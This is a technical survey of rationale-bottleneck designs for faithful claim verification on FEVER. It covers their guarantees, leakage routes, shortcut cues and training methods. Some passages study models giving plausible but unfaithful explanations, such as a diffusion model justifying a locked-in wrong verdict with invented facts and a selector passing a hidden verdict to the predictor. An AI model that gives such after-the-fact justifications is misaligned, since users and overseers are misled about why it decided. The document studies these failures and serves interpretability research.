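# Select-then-predict and rationale-bottleneck designs for faithful claim verification

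## What a rationale bottleneck guarantees

A claim verifier checks a claim against a text, called the evidence, and gives a verdict of supported, refuted or, in many versions of the task, not enough information. Most current verifiers are neural networks, and a reader can't tell from the verdict alone which part of the evidence led to it.

The usual examples come from FEVER, a dataset of claims to check against Wikipedia. In *Why do you think that?*, Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych (2020) reproduce one FEVER claim, that Joan Crawford has had four marriages, with part of its document. The verdict is "supported", and either of two sentences in the document is enough to reach it. One reads "Crawford married four times." The other reports that her first three marriages ended in divorce and the last with the death of her husband Alfred Steele, so the reader has to add up the marriages. The document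 also describes Crawford's withdrawal from public life after unflattering photographs appeared in 1974 and her poor relationship with her two older children, neither of which bears on the claim.

Either sentence would therefore make a good rationale, which is the part of the evidence that a verifier extracts and shows as the reason for its verdict. In a rationale bottleneck design, one component (the selector) reads everything and extracts the rationale, and a second (the verdict model) gives the verdict without receiving any other evidence. This guarantees that the reader sees all the evidence the verdict model received, but people often take it to guarantee much more.

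### FEVER and its ERASER version

Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) built the *FEVER* dataset in two stages. First, annotators wrote claims from sentences in the opening sections of about 50,000 popular Wikipedia pages, then altered the claims, for instance by negating them, swapping one entity for another or making them more general. In the second stage, annotators who knew the page but not the original sentence labelled each claim as supported, refuted or not enough information. For the first two labels, they also recorded the sentences that justified their choice. The dataset contains 185,445 labelled claims.

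The labelling guideline is itself close to a bottleneck. It required annotators to judge whether the selected sentences alone, without world knowledge, would give them strong reason to believe or disbelieve the claim. For example, a sentence calling Shakira a Colombian singer does not refute the claim that she is Canadian, because people can hold two citizenships, so the right label is "not enough information".

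The recorded sentences, FEVER's gold rationales, are mostly sound but incomplete. Thorne and colleagues compared them with evidence from expert annotators who searched the whole of Wikipedia with no suggested time limit, and found 95.42% precision and 72.36% recall. For the claim that Akshay Kumar is an actor, an expert added 34 more sentences, most of them from film listings. A selector can therefore lose points for picking a good sentence that nobody marked.

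Most experiments on rationale bottlenecks for claim verification use a reduced version of FEVER. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) created it for *ERASER*, a benchmark that combines seven datasets with human-marked rationales. They removed claims labelled "not enough information" and claims whose evidence lay in more than one document. This left 97,957 claims for training, 6,122 for validation and 6,111 for testing, all either supported or refuted. Each claim comes with a document of about 12 sentences and 327 tokens (words or punctuation marks). The gold rationale consists of whole sentences and takes up about a fifth of the document.

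These choices make the selector's task easier. The verifier is given the document, and by Glockner and colleagues' count, 96,702 of the training claims (nearly 99%) need only one sentence. The document also always contains enough evidence to settle the claim, so results on this version cannot show what a selector does when the evidence is insufficient, which will happen often in ordinary use.

### Explanations written after the verdict

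An explanation is faithful if it reflects what determined the verdict, and plausible if people find it convincing. An explanation can easily be plausible without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, give the example of a separate text generator that learns from human explanations to explain another model's decisions. Its explanations will tend to sound right, but nothing ensures that they reflect how the other model made its decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg also imagine a judge who sees a prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend and believes that the attached explanation reflects the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind in this situation, because it can have legal consequences.

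*Reasoning or Rationalization?* (Devasier, 2026) measured something similar in claim verification. It tested LLaDA-8B, a masked diffusion language model, which fills in its whole output over repeated passes instead of writing from left to right as most language models do. The model settled on a verdict within the first few passes, even when the prompt asked for the justification first. Devasier then locked a wrong verdict into the output and let the model fill in the justification around it. The justification contradicted the wrong verdict in 44% of cases. In the other 56%, as judged by a second language model, it supported the wrong verdict through bad logic, invented facts or some other failure.

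The justifications did affect the verdicts, though. When Devasier supplied the corrupted ones and asked only for a verdict, accuracy was 57.3%, compared with 97.1% with the dataset's human-written justifications. So a justification can change a verdict without accurately describing how the model first reached it. In a rationale bottleneck, the verdict model does not see the full evidence, so it cannot have formed an earlier verdict from it, but the selector may have.

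### The two-part model

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, proposed the design that later work builds on. They called the selector a generator and the verdict model an encoder. Their main task was to predict beer ratings from written reviews. For a five-star rating of a beer's look, the rationale would be the phrase "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". They wanted a rationale to be short and coherent, and to give nearly the same prediction as the full text. They trained the two components together on reviews labelled only with ratings, not with rationales.

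In symbols, the system computes

h = s(x)

verdict = p(h ⊙ x)

where x is the input, s is the selector and p is the verdict model. The mask h is a list of ones and zeros, one for each token or sentence, and the operation ⊙ blanks out everything that has a zero. In claim verification both components usually receive the whole claim, and the mask applies only to the evidence. Suppose the Crawford document has four sentences and the selector outputs 0, 1, 0, 0. The verdict model then receives the claim and "Crawford married four times", and gives its verdict from those.

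A rationale bottleneck guarantees that the verdict model receives no evidence from outside the rationale. If the mask stays fixed, rewriting the unselected sentences in any way changes neither the verdict model's input nor its output. This exclusion guarantee holds however large or opaque the verdict model is. Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, base their case for the design on this guarantee and call the resulting explanations faithful by construction.

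The exclusion guarantee holds only if the implementation follows the formula and blanks the unselected words in the raw text. In a transformer, the network type behind nearly all current language models, the internal vector for one word can carry information from every other word in the text. A system that runs the full document through a transformer and then passes on the vectors of the selected words therefore has no such guarantee. DeYoung and colleagues also require the two components to be independent networks.

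The guarantee also covers only the verdict model p, not the selector s. The full system computes p(s(x) ⊙ x), so the input x affects the verdict through the mask s(x) as well as through the text that p reads. The verdict model did not read the sentence about Alfred Steele, but the selector did. Rewriting that sentence may change the mask, which may change the rationale and the verdict, so we can't conclude that the sentence played no part in the verdict.

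Published descriptions often conflate the two. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) describes the design as ensuring that the selected words were responsible for the classification. DeYoung and colleagues treat models of this kind as inherently faithful, so they report only agreement with human rationales for them, not faithfulness scores. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* warns that a claim of inherent interpretability should be verified before it is accepted. Attention weights, the scores by which a transformer mixes information between words, were also once considered inherently interpretable, but later work cast doubt on this.

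The exclusion guarantee holds however good or bad the selection is, so even a selector that picked text at random would satisfy it. Jain and colleagues had people classify film reviews from short extracts. Accuracy was 84% with random contiguous extracts, 92% with the best extracts from their own system and 99% with human-marked ones. People found the random extracts about as readable as the human-marked ones (3.80 and 3.82 on a five-point scale). On a reading-comprehension task, the corresponding accuracies were 65%, 69% and 87%.

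### What the guarantee leaves open

Jain and colleagues can guarantee which part of the document the classifier in their system, FRESH, used. They acknowledge that they cannot readily tell why the system selected that part, and that they do not clearly understand how the classifier gets from the rationale to its output.

*The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (Zheng, Booth and colleagues, 2021) gives some evidence of how hard the selector is to understand. Zheng and colleagues trained two rationale models on film-review sentences, then replaced single words with near-synonyms, such as "story" with "narrative". They kept only the replacements that didn't change the predicted label, so the rationale should not have changed either. It changed in 33.5% of cases for one model and 22.6% for the other. In the less stable model, which was also the more accurate one, over 70% of the changes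 in selection were to words other than the one replaced. Zheng and colleagues then showed graduate students with machine-learning knowledge ten real decisions by the model and asked them to match rationales to the original and altered sentences. The students got 45 of 80 pairs right, about what guessing would give. These were small models on sentiment data, and a sentence-level selector on FEVER may well be more stable, but the formula does not guarantee it.

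The bottleneck also leaves open how the verdict model uses the rationale. Glockner and colleagues point out that their rationales are faithful only at the level of sentences, because the verdict model receives the whole sentence and may rely on one word of it. The model may also rely on the claim. FEVER claims contain phrases that correlate strongly with one label, so a model can often guess the verdict from the claim's wording. In 2019, Schuster and colleagues built a symmetric test set that adds new claims and evidence so that these cues stop working. Glockner and colleagues used it to test their verifier, which bases each verdict on a single sentence. Its F1 score (a measure of classification quality, here out of 100) was 90.1 on the ordinary test set and 65.1 on the symmetric one. A standard model that read the full document scored 90.2 and 64.5. The bottleneck barely reduced reliance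 on these cues, as expected, since the claim doesn't pass through it.

*Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026) checks for the same problem on FEVER by swapping the evidence while keeping the claim fixed, so any change in the output must come from the evidence. If the claim is swapped too, a model that reads only the claim can still follow the change in label.

The selector may, in effect, have already predicted the verdict, since it has access to the claim and all the evidence. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, describe how a system that supposedly selects and then predicts may in fact predict, select and predict again, with the selector's choice passing its hidden verdict to the verdict model. They list what a viewer might take a highlighted text to mean, including that it supports the verdict, that it is sufficient for the verdict,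 that it was selected before the verdict was predicted, and that it contains all the information that mattered. In their view, the design guarantees none of these, particularly when both components have been trained on the task's labels.

Sufficiency holds by construction only for the verdict model, which did get its verdict from the highlighted text alone. If that model has learned to follow cues from the selector, the same text may give a human reader no grounds for the verdict. Zheng and colleagues go further and argue that the bottleneck provides no intrinsic interpretability when both networks are sufficiently flexible. Their claim is fair if interpretability means understanding why the system as a whole gave this verdict. But it seems too strong if it means that the reader learns nothing, because the exclusion guarantee still holds.

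Part of this dispute is about what "faithful" means. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that the literature accepts a highlight as faithful if it was provably the verdict model's only input, and the bottleneck fully meets this standard. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. The students in Zheng and colleagues' study failed a very similar task. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) separates whether an explanation reflects the decision process from whether the prediction causally depends on it. A bottleneck largely ensures causal dependence, since evidence can reach the verdict model only through the selection, but builders still have to test whether the explanation reflects the decision process.

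### Disputing, debugging and taking advice

Whether the exclusion guarantee is worth having depends on what someone uses a rationale for. Jacovi and Goldberg name three purposes: disputing a decision, debugging a model, and taking advice from it.

Someone who disputes a verdict can object that the system wrongly ignored a sentence outside the rationale, or that the rationale does not justify the verdict. The exclusion guarantee gives the first objection a factual basis, because the verdict model did not have that sentence. The guarantee is less useful to the system's owner, who cannot show that a sensitive detail in the document had no influence merely by pointing out that it lies outside the rationale.

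Splitting the verifier into two components can help locate errors. If the verifier refutes the Crawford claim and the rationale is the sentence about her children, the selector chose the wrong sentence. If it refutes the claim based on "Crawford married four times", the error is in the verdict model and needs a different fix. This diagnosis works only if the selector just selects evidence and the verdict model alone decides the verdict. A selector that implicitly decides the verdict can cause a bad rationale, a wrong verdict, or a plausible-looking pair of the two, and neither diagnosis would identify the cause.

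Advice is the most common use of rationales and depends least on the guarantee. A user who does not know the right answer uses the rationale to decide how much to trust the verdict. This can help even when the rationale is unfaithful. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* describes a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when it is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with these highlights, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the system decides. Better user decisions are therefore not evidence of faithfulness.

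In *Show Me the Work*, Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025) interviewed ten professional fact-checkers from five continents, who wanted explanations that trace the model's reasoning path, refer to specific evidence, and point out uncertainty and missing information. A rationale bottleneck provides the specific evidence, but the only reasoning it can show is the step from rationale to verdict. A selector that must always return something also has no obvious way to report missing information.

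For users who must accept or reject a verdict, the surrounding evidence may matter as much as the explanation. In a fact-checking experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants relied mainly on the evidence, and explanations generally complemented it without replacing it. Glockner and colleagues recommend always showing the extracted sentence in its context. In the Crawford document, for example, the sentence about divorces begins "Her first three marriages", and readers who see only that sentence can't tell whose marriages it describes.

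## Deciding what the verdict model may see

A verdict model that receives only the sentence about divorces has the same problem as the reader. The claim names Joan Crawford, so the model can probably infer whose marriages these were, but other references will be harder to resolve. A builder could let the selector pass on more sentences, or give the verdict model sentence vectors that already reflect the rest of the document. Extra sentences only make the rationale longer, but the vectors remove the exclusion guarantee because unselected text can then influence the verdict, although the verifier looks the same from outside.

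### The unit and the length budget

A mask can have one entry per token or one per sentence. Token masks are more precise, but they can leave scattered words. Jain and colleagues compared rationales made from the highest-scoring tokens, regardless of position, with rationales made from the run of consecutive tokens with the highest total score. The scattered tokens gave slightly better classification overall, but people found them harder to read. On reading-comprehension passages, people rated the scattered tokens 2.50 out of 5 for readability and the runs 3.68.

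Selecting scattered tokens can also change the meaning of the evidence, which is risky in claim verification. A token selector could reduce the sentence about Crawford's divorces to "three marriages", which seems to refute the claim that she had four. The exclusion guarantee would still hold, but the rationale would misrepresent the document.

Whole sentences mostly avoid this. Glockner and colleagues chose them as a compromise between keeping enough meaning in each candidate and limiting how much it contains. Claims that need two or more sentences are harder, since a 12-sentence document has 66 possible pairs and 220 possible triples. Running every combination through BERT, a standard transformer for reading text, took too much memory, so they encoded each sentence separately with the claim and merged the vectors of each pair. This preserves the exclusion guarantee, but the model never reads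 the two sentences together, so it can't connect "her" in one with a name in the other. Apart from models trained on gold rationales for a multi-sentence task, none of their models chose two sentences in more than 1.3% of cases. A verdict model that reads all the selected sentences as one text can make connections between them.

The length budget matters because the guarantee that the verdict model reads only the rationale means little if the rationale includes almost all of the input. In *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction*, Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues (2020) set the budget for FEVER at 20% of the sentences. That is two or three sentences in a typical document, although one is nearly always enough. Larger budgets raised accuracy and lowered agreement with human rationales. One version of the system had a simple penalty on length and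 learned its own budget. It selected 98% of the input and reached an F1 of 89.0 on the FEVER validation set, compared with 84.4 under the fixed budget.

Jain and colleagues saw similar behaviour in two earlier systems, which tended to select either the whole text or none of it. They therefore cut every rationale to a fixed length before passing it to the classifier. Fixing the length also keeps the selector from signalling a verdict through how much it selects, a form of leakage discussed later.

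### Removing the unselected text

*Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022) describes three ways to remove a token: deleting it, which shortens the input; replacing it with a mask token; or setting the attention weights on it to zero. A builder can also replace the token's vector with zeros.

Cutting the unselected sentences is the easiest method to get right. The verdict model receives a new string containing only the claim and the selected sentences. The string also doesn't show where the selected sentences stood or how much text lay between them. Replacing the unselected text with zeros or mask tokens usually preserves those positions, which gives a selector more ways to pass on a hidden verdict.

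Zeros and mask tokens exclude the content of unselected text if the system inserts them before any encoding. But Jain and colleagues warn that zeroed token vectors may harm transformer training, especially when the lower layers are frozen. Blanked text is also probably unlike an ordinary model's training data, as *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) points out. This matters when someone puts an existing verifier behind a new selector. Jain and colleagues avoid the mismatch by training their classifier only on extracted text.

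Each layer of a transformer mixes information between words, using several sets of attention weights (called heads) in parallel. An attention mask therefore excludes a sentence only if it sets the weights on that sentence to zero in every head of every layer. If the mask starts at the second layer, the selected words' representations already contain information from the unselected ones.

A mask can also block the direct route but leave an indirect one open. For its experiments on the board game Go, Ananthula and Kumarappan's *Decodable but Not Faithful* describes a mask that lets the verdict positions attend only to the explanation. They say this makes it structurally impossible to bypass the explanation. But the explanation positions can attend to the whole board, so their vectors can carry facts about the board that the explanation's words never mention.

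The same thing happens when a verifier encodes a document before selecting from it because, as Jain and colleagues point out, each word's vector may carry information from any other word. Suppose a transformer encodes the full Crawford document and the selector picks the sentence about her divorces. That sentence's vector may already contain the fact that "Crawford married four times", and zeroing the other sentences' vectors does not remove it. The reader would see the divorce sentence and wrongly conclude that the verdict came from it alone.

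In *A Paragraph-level Multi-task Learning Model for Scientific Fact-Verification*, Li, Burns and Peng (2020) built a verifier that checks scientific claims against the abstracts of papers. BERT reads the claim and the whole abstract together, the system computes a vector for each sentence, and only the vectors of the selected sentences go to the component that gives the verdict. They wanted each sentence's vector to reflect the neighbouring sentences, because the sentences that settle a claim often depend on each other. Given the right abstracts, their joint model reached an F1 of 79.8 on verdicts, against 76.0 for VeriSci, an earlier system whose verdict model reads the extracted sentences as plain text. Some of the gain may come from the unselected sentences, which the reader does not see, though the two systems also differ in other ways, including how they were trained.

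Paranjape and colleagues are less clear about what the verdict model receives in their system, Sparse IB. They define the rationale as the mask multiplied by sentence vectors, which the selector computes from the full input. If the verdict model received those vectors, the system would have the same leak. However, they also apply the mask in every layer and head of a second transformer, and an appendix gives that transformer's input as the claim followed by the masked text. The second transformer therefore probably encodes the words again with the unselected ones hidden, which would preserve the guarantee, but anyone relying on the system should check its code.

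The safer version to copy is from *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2022), which adapts the system with two separate BERT encoders and a verdict model that uses only the masked input.

Glockner and colleagues' single-sentence model avoids the question by encoding each sentence separately with the claim. The same network scores the sentences and predicts the verdicts, but the exclusion guarantee still holds because no sentence's vector depends on another sentence. Rewriting an unselected sentence can change the verdict only if it raises that sentence's score above the selected sentence's.

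### What the claim gives away

The three bottleneck designs above leave the claim, or the question in other tasks, fully visible. Paranjape and colleagues assume this input is essential to the prediction. Jain and colleagues extract rationales only from the document, which is usually much longer and more informative than the question. Hiding part of a claim would also change what the model is checking. For example, the Crawford claim means something different without the word "four". A selector that chose words from the claim could show which parts the verdict model had used, but it could also replace a hard claim with an easier one. Most builders should keep the claim whole and measure how accurate the verdict model is when it sees only the claim.

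A verdict model that sees only the claim can often give the right verdict on FEVER. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained BERT on the claims alone. It reached 61.7% accuracy over the three verdicts, compared with 33.3% for always giving the same verdict. Much of this probably comes from how annotators altered the claims. In the training set, 83% of claims containing "did not" are labelled refuted, as are 90% of those containing "yet to".

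The problem is larger with only two verdicts, as in the ERASER version. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) gives an accuracy of 79.09% for a model that read only the claim and 92.24% for one that also read the evidence. A bottleneck whose verdict model ignored the rationale could therefore be right almost 80% of the time, and the exclusion guarantee would still hold.

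Other datasets have much weaker cues. On *FEVEROUS* (2021), which includes evidence from tables, a claim-only model scored 58%, compared with 56% for always choosing the most common verdict. On *AmbiFC* (2021), whose claims come from real information needs, the figures were 62.2% and 60.5%.

Glockner and colleagues designed their model to show when it needs no evidence. For a document with *n* sentences, it evaluates *n* + 1 inputs: the claim paired with each sentence in turn, and the claim alone. It scores each verdict on each input and treats the highest score as its confidence in that input. The input with the highest confidence supplies both the rationale and the verdict. If that input is the claim alone, the rationale is empty, so the reader can see that the verdict used no evidence.

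The model rarely selected the claim alone, even without training on gold rationales. However, its large drop on the symmetric test set suggests that claim wording still mattered a great deal. To build that set, Schuster and colleagues wrote a counterpart to each claim and its evidence. For example, one pair contains the claim that Tim Roth is an English actor and a sentence calling him English, while in its counterpart the claim and sentence both call him American. Combining each claim with the other's evidence gives two refuted examples. Every claim is then supported once and refuted once, so a model that reads only claims can do no better than guess.

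Training on gold rationales raised Glockner and colleagues' symmetric score from 65.1 to 67.8, but the standard deviation across runs was 3.7, so the improvement is uncertain. With or without this training, the selection of a sentence was weak evidence that the verdict depended on it. A sentence can be selected for adding slightly to the model's confidence, even if most of that confidence comes from the claim's wording.

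The symmetric set may exaggerate the problem somewhat. Some of its evidence is false in the real world, such as a sentence saying that Magic Johnson played for the Giants and no other team, so facts stored in the model's weights could account for part of the drop. Glockner and colleagues also tested on only 717 examples.

Reweighting the training data helps a little. Schuster and colleagues gave more weight to training claims whose wording points to the wrong verdict. This raised BERT's accuracy on the newly written pairs from 58.3% to 61.6% but lowered it on ordinary FEVER from 86.2% to 84.6%.

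### Changing the evidence under a fixed claim

Swapping the evidence tests more directly whether a model uses it. In *Decodable but Not Faithful*, Ananthula and Kumarappan fine-tuned GPT-2 on 50,000 FEVER examples covering all three verdicts. They also trained a small classifier, called a head, to predict the verdict from the average of the model's internal vectors over part of the input. They then replaced the evidence but kept the claim, and recorded whether the head gave the verdict matching the new evidence or kept the original one. They repeated the experiment with a small transformer trained from scratch.

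| Model and positions read by the head | Accuracy | Followed new evidence | Kept original verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, evidence only | 44% | 46% | 23% |
| GPT-2, whole sequence | 84% | 34% | 45% |
| From scratch, evidence only | 44% | 42% | 31% |
| From scratch, whole sequence | 99% | 98% | 1% |

Ananthula and Kumarappan's evidence-only head had to give a verdict without any information about the claim. The evidence came before the claim in the input, and GPT-2 reads from left to right, so the vector at each position reflects only the text up to that point. The head's 44% therefore shows little more than that some kinds of evidence tend to go with some verdicts. Holding the claim fixed could not affect this head either, and it followed the new evidence about 46% of the time whether or not the claim also changed. This undermines the paper's conclusion that the evidence-only head is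 the better test of whether a model reads the evidence, and that heads with access to the claim gain accuracy from its wording.

The claim positions came after the evidence, so they could contain information from it. A head that read only those positions also scored 84%, but this was not a claim-only result. The gap between 84% and 44% therefore does not measure how much the model relied on shortcuts.

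The swaps with the whole-sequence head are more informative, but the two models gave conflicting results. In GPT-2, this head kept the original verdict more often than it followed the new evidence, as expected if it relied on the claim's wording. In the smaller model, it almost always followed the new evidence. That model's 99% accuracy is suspicious because a much stronger pretrained model with access to the evidence reached 88.93% on three-verdict FEVER in *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation*. One possible explanation is that the average over the whole sequence included the verdict label at its end.

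Swapping the evidence while keeping the claim fixed is still a good test. A builder using a left-to-right model should put the claim before the evidence and run the rationale through the verdict model as new text instead of reusing vectors from the full document.

### When the evidence is not enough

A verdict of supported or refuted depends on particular sentences, but "not enough information" depends on the whole document containing no sentences that settle the claim. Thorne and colleagues' annotators recorded no evidence for this verdict, so FEVER's gold rationales provide no examples of it for training a selector. A verdict model behind a bottleneck can establish only that the rationale fails to settle the claim. The verdict is correct only if the selector has not missed evidence elsewhere in the document, and the exclusion guarantee does not help the reader check that.

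Li and colleagues add a dummy sentence, "@", to the start of each abstract for cases where the selector picks nothing. The verdict component then receives the dummy's vector and should answer that there is not enough information. A final rule forces this answer whenever the rationale is empty. The rule is clear to users, but it means that the selector alone decides these verdicts. Because BERT encodes the dummy together with the whole abstract, the dummy's vector can also carry content from sentences the selector left out.

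A verifier without this option may treat missing evidence as evidence against the claim. Glockner and colleagues found signs of this in MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset where the model judges proposed answers true or false. When they deleted the gold rationales from the documents, a full-text BERT still labelled 81.8% of the false answers correctly, but only 28.4% of the true ones. Their single-sentence model picked a gold sentence for 79.4% of the true answers it got right, but only 36.2% of the false ones. Training on gold rationales raised the figure for false answers to 80.3% but barely changed the best accuracy on the task, so the model had learned to pick a relevant sentence that it didn't need for the verdict.

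Glockner and colleagues recommend adding unanswerable examples to future datasets. For a claim verifier, this means training and testing on documents that discuss the subject of the claim without settling it. When the verifier returns "not enough information", it should identify the document the selector searched, because readers cannot tell from the rationale alone whether the selector missed anything.

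### Checklist

- Find out whether the verdict model receives words or vectors. If it receives vectors, check what the network that produced them had read.
- Fix the mask, replace all the unselected text with other text of the same length, and run the verdict model again. Its scores should not change beyond rounding error.
- Report the unit of selection and the average share of the evidence selected alongside the accuracy.
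- Train a claim-only model on the same data and report its accuracy next to the verifier's.
- Swap the evidence under a fixed claim, and make sure that the verdict model reads both.
- Decide what an empty rationale means, then delete the gold sentences from some test documents and see which verdicts come back.

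## Training the selector and the verdict model

A training program adjusts a neural network's weights in many small steps to reduce the loss, a single number that measures the network's error. It chooses each step using the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with each weight. This works badly for a selector, which either includes a sentence or leaves it out. A tiny change in the selector's weights almost never changes the mask, the set of sentences it includes, so the verdict loss stays the same and the gradient provides no correction.

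The selector can learn from gold rationales if annotators have marked them, but Glockner and colleagues point out that such annotations are expensive and often unavailable. Without them, either another model has to supply the labels, or the selector has to learn indirectly from the verdict loss.

The verdict loss is usually cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct verdict. The loss is 0.11 when that probability is 0.9, 0.69 when it is 0.5, and 2.30 when it is 0.1.

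### A pipeline trained on gold rationales

The BERT-to-BERT baseline in ERASER needs a gold rationale for every training claim. DeYoung and colleagues train its two components separately, with no shared weights:

1. For the selector, BERT reads the claim with one sentence of the document and estimates the probability *s* that the sentence belongs to the rationale. The loss is −log *s* for a gold sentence and −log(1 − *s*) for any other. Each epoch (one pass through the training data) uses a fresh random sample of the other sentences.
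2. For the verdict model, a second BERT reads the claim with the gold rationale and predicts the verdict, using cross-entropy.

On a new claim, the selector scores every sentence and the verdict model receives the one with the highest score.

Both stages are ordinary classification, so training is usually stable. However, the verdict model trains on gold rationales, a shortcut called teacher forcing, and then has to work with whatever the selector picks. If the selector picks the sentence about Crawford's children, the verdict model must classify the claim as supported or refuted from a kind of input that was absent from its training. Training the verdict model on the selector's own choices can reduce this mismatch. Those choices should come from claims that the selector did not train on, because it makes unusually few mistakes on claims it has trained on.

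When gold rationales are incomplete, the random sample of other sentences may include good evidence that nobody marked, which trains the selector to reject it. This is probably uncommon within a single document. DeYoung and colleagues re-annotated 24 FEVER documents and found close agreement with the existing rationales (Cohen's kappa of 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

The method is simple, but its results are not easy to reproduce. Paranjape and colleagues trained the same pipeline, and it scored almost three points lower on FEVER than DeYoung and colleagues had reported.

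### FRESH and its support model

FRESH also trains the two components separately, but it needs only verdict labels. Jain and colleagues get the selection labels from another model:

1. Train a support model to predict the verdict from the full text.
2. Score each word by how much the support model appears to use it.
3. Keep the *k* words with the highest scores, or the run of *k* consecutive words with the highest total.
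4. Train a new verdict model on these extracts alone.

Jain and colleagues tried scoring words by attention and by gradients. BERT places a special marker at the start of its input and classifies the text from the marker's vector. A word's attention score is the attention weight from the marker to that word in the second-to-last layer, averaged over all the heads. If BERT splits a word into pieces, the pieces' scores are added together. The gradient score measures how strongly a small change in a word's vector would affect the support model's output.

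They set the extract length *k* to the average length of the human rationales in each dataset, rounded to the nearest 10% of the document, or to 20% if there were none. They also tried sharing one budget across a whole dataset, so that some documents got longer extracts than others. They concluded that this made no significant difference, but in their results the shared budget did significantly worse on news articles and film reviews when the extracts were runs of consecutive text. A fixed share per document is simpler and works at least as well.

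For claim verification, a builder would probably want to select whole sentences. An easy adaptation is to average the word scores within each sentence and keep the sentences with the highest averages. Averaging prevents long sentences from scoring higher just because they contain more words.

The scores do not have to be faithful to the support model. Attention weights may be a poor account of how that model reached its verdict, but the exclusion guarantee holds because the new verdict model still receives only the extracts. Poor scores can still do harm by selecting irrelevant text. This is a particular risk on FEVER, where a support model can get most verdicts right from the claim's wording without attending to the right sentence. Jain and colleagues did not include FEVER among their five datasets, so a builder should check the extracts before training anything on them.

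The support model has to stay in the system after training to score the words of each new document, unless a builder trains a separate extractor to imitate its selections. In Jain and colleagues' experiments, the extractor did not improve results by itself, but it let them train on human rationales as well. Adding those rationales helped slightly on a dataset of clinical trial reports and not at all on MultiRC.

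Training FRESH is predictable because each model has a fixed target and there are no penalty weights to tune. However, the selector gets no training signal from the verdict model's errors, so if the support model consistently misses a certain kind of evidence, later training will not correct it.

### Joint training with REINFORCE

Lei and colleagues let the verdict loss train both components. Their selector gives each word a probability of selection and then draws a mask at random from those probabilities. The cost of a mask is

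cost = verdict loss + λ₁ × (words selected) + λ₂ × (switches)

where a switch is any point at which the mask changes from 0 to 1 or back. The masks 0, 1, 1, 1, 0 and 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 both select three words, but they have two and four switches. Lei and colleagues set λ₂ to twice λ₁ in their beer-review experiments, so the selection penalties are 7λ₁ and 11λ₁, and the unbroken phrase is cheaper. Their verdict loss was squared error, because they were predicting ratings. A claim verifier would use cross-entropy.

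Training should lower the average loss over all the masks the selector might draw. A 12-sentence document has 4,096 possible sentence masks, few enough to enumerate, but a 327-token document has about 10⁹⁸ token masks, which is far too many. Lei and colleagues therefore estimate the gradient from a few random masks using REINFORCE.

The derivation takes two steps. The average cost is the sum, over all masks, of each mask's cost times its probability. Once a mask is fixed, its cost does not depend on the selector's weights, so the gradient affects only the probability. And the gradient of a probability *p* equals *p* times the gradient of log *p*. Together these give

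gradient of the average cost = average of [cost × gradient of log p(mask)]

The right-hand side is an average over masks, so a few random draws can estimate it.

Suppose the selector draws two masks for the Crawford claim. The first selects "Crawford married four times" and has a loss of 0.1, while the second selects the sentence about her children and has a loss of 0.9. The update makes both masks less likely, but it weights the second nine times as heavily. Over many draws, masks with lower loss become more likely. Subtracting a typical loss, here 0.5, makes the gradient estimate less noisy without changing its average. The first mask then scores −0.4 and becomes more likely, while the second scores +0.4 and becomes less likely. Lei and colleagues suggest this kind of noise reduction as an improvement.

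The estimate is noisy because the selector receives a single number for the whole mask, with no indication of which words helped. This number is even less informative early in training, when the verdict model can't yet predict well from any rationale. Lei and colleagues saw poor rationales in the first epochs and then a sharp improvement. A selector that took its earlier choices into account learned faster than one that chose each word independently, but both reached similar results in the end.

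Verdict labels also cannot teach a selector to distinguish between two passages that tend to support the same verdict. In the beer reviews, ratings for different aspects had an average correlation of 63.5%, so a selector trained on smell ratings could do fairly well by choosing text about taste. Lei and colleagues avoided this by training on a subset of reviews in which the ratings were less correlated. Someone building a claim verifier will rarely be able to filter the data as cleanly.

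Other groups have found the method difficult to use. Jain and colleagues changed the length penalty so that it applied only above a target length, then tried 20 combinations of λ₁ and λ₂ per dataset. Many of the runs still ended in the all-or-nothing selections mentioned earlier, and each new target length required another search. When DeYoung and colleagues trained the system on FEVER without gold rationales, its selections had no measurable overlap with the human ones. Better language models have not removed the problem. *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025) describes these systems as hard to train and cites experiments in which pretrained models led to poor rationales.

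### Sparse IB

Paranjape and colleagues also found REINFORCE unstable. Their system, Sparse IB, keeps joint training but replaces both the length penalty and the method of sampling. Its loss for one example is

loss = average of [−log q(correct verdict | claim, masked evidence)] + β × Σⱼ KL(pⱼ ‖ π)

Here *q* is the verdict model's probability, *pⱼ* is the probability that the selector includes sentence *j*, and π is the share of sentences that the builder wants it to include. The KL divergence measures how far *pⱼ* is from π:

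KL(p ‖ π) = p log(p / π) + (1 − p) log((1 − p) / (1 − π))

The name comes from the information bottleneck, a principle for compressing an input while keeping the information needed to predict an output. The KL term limits how much the mask depends on the particular document, and the verdict term rewards masks that keep useful evidence.

With π at 0.2, their setting for FEVER, the penalty is zero for a sentence with a probability of 0.2 and rises to 1.15 at 0.9 and 1.61 at 1. It is also 0.22 at a probability of 0, so it discourages dropping every sentence, whereas a plain length penalty would be lowest in that case. This controls length better. On FEVER, the selector included 21% of sentences on average, compared with 17% under a length penalty that stopped at the target. On BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions with the same 20% target, the figures were 22% and 4%.

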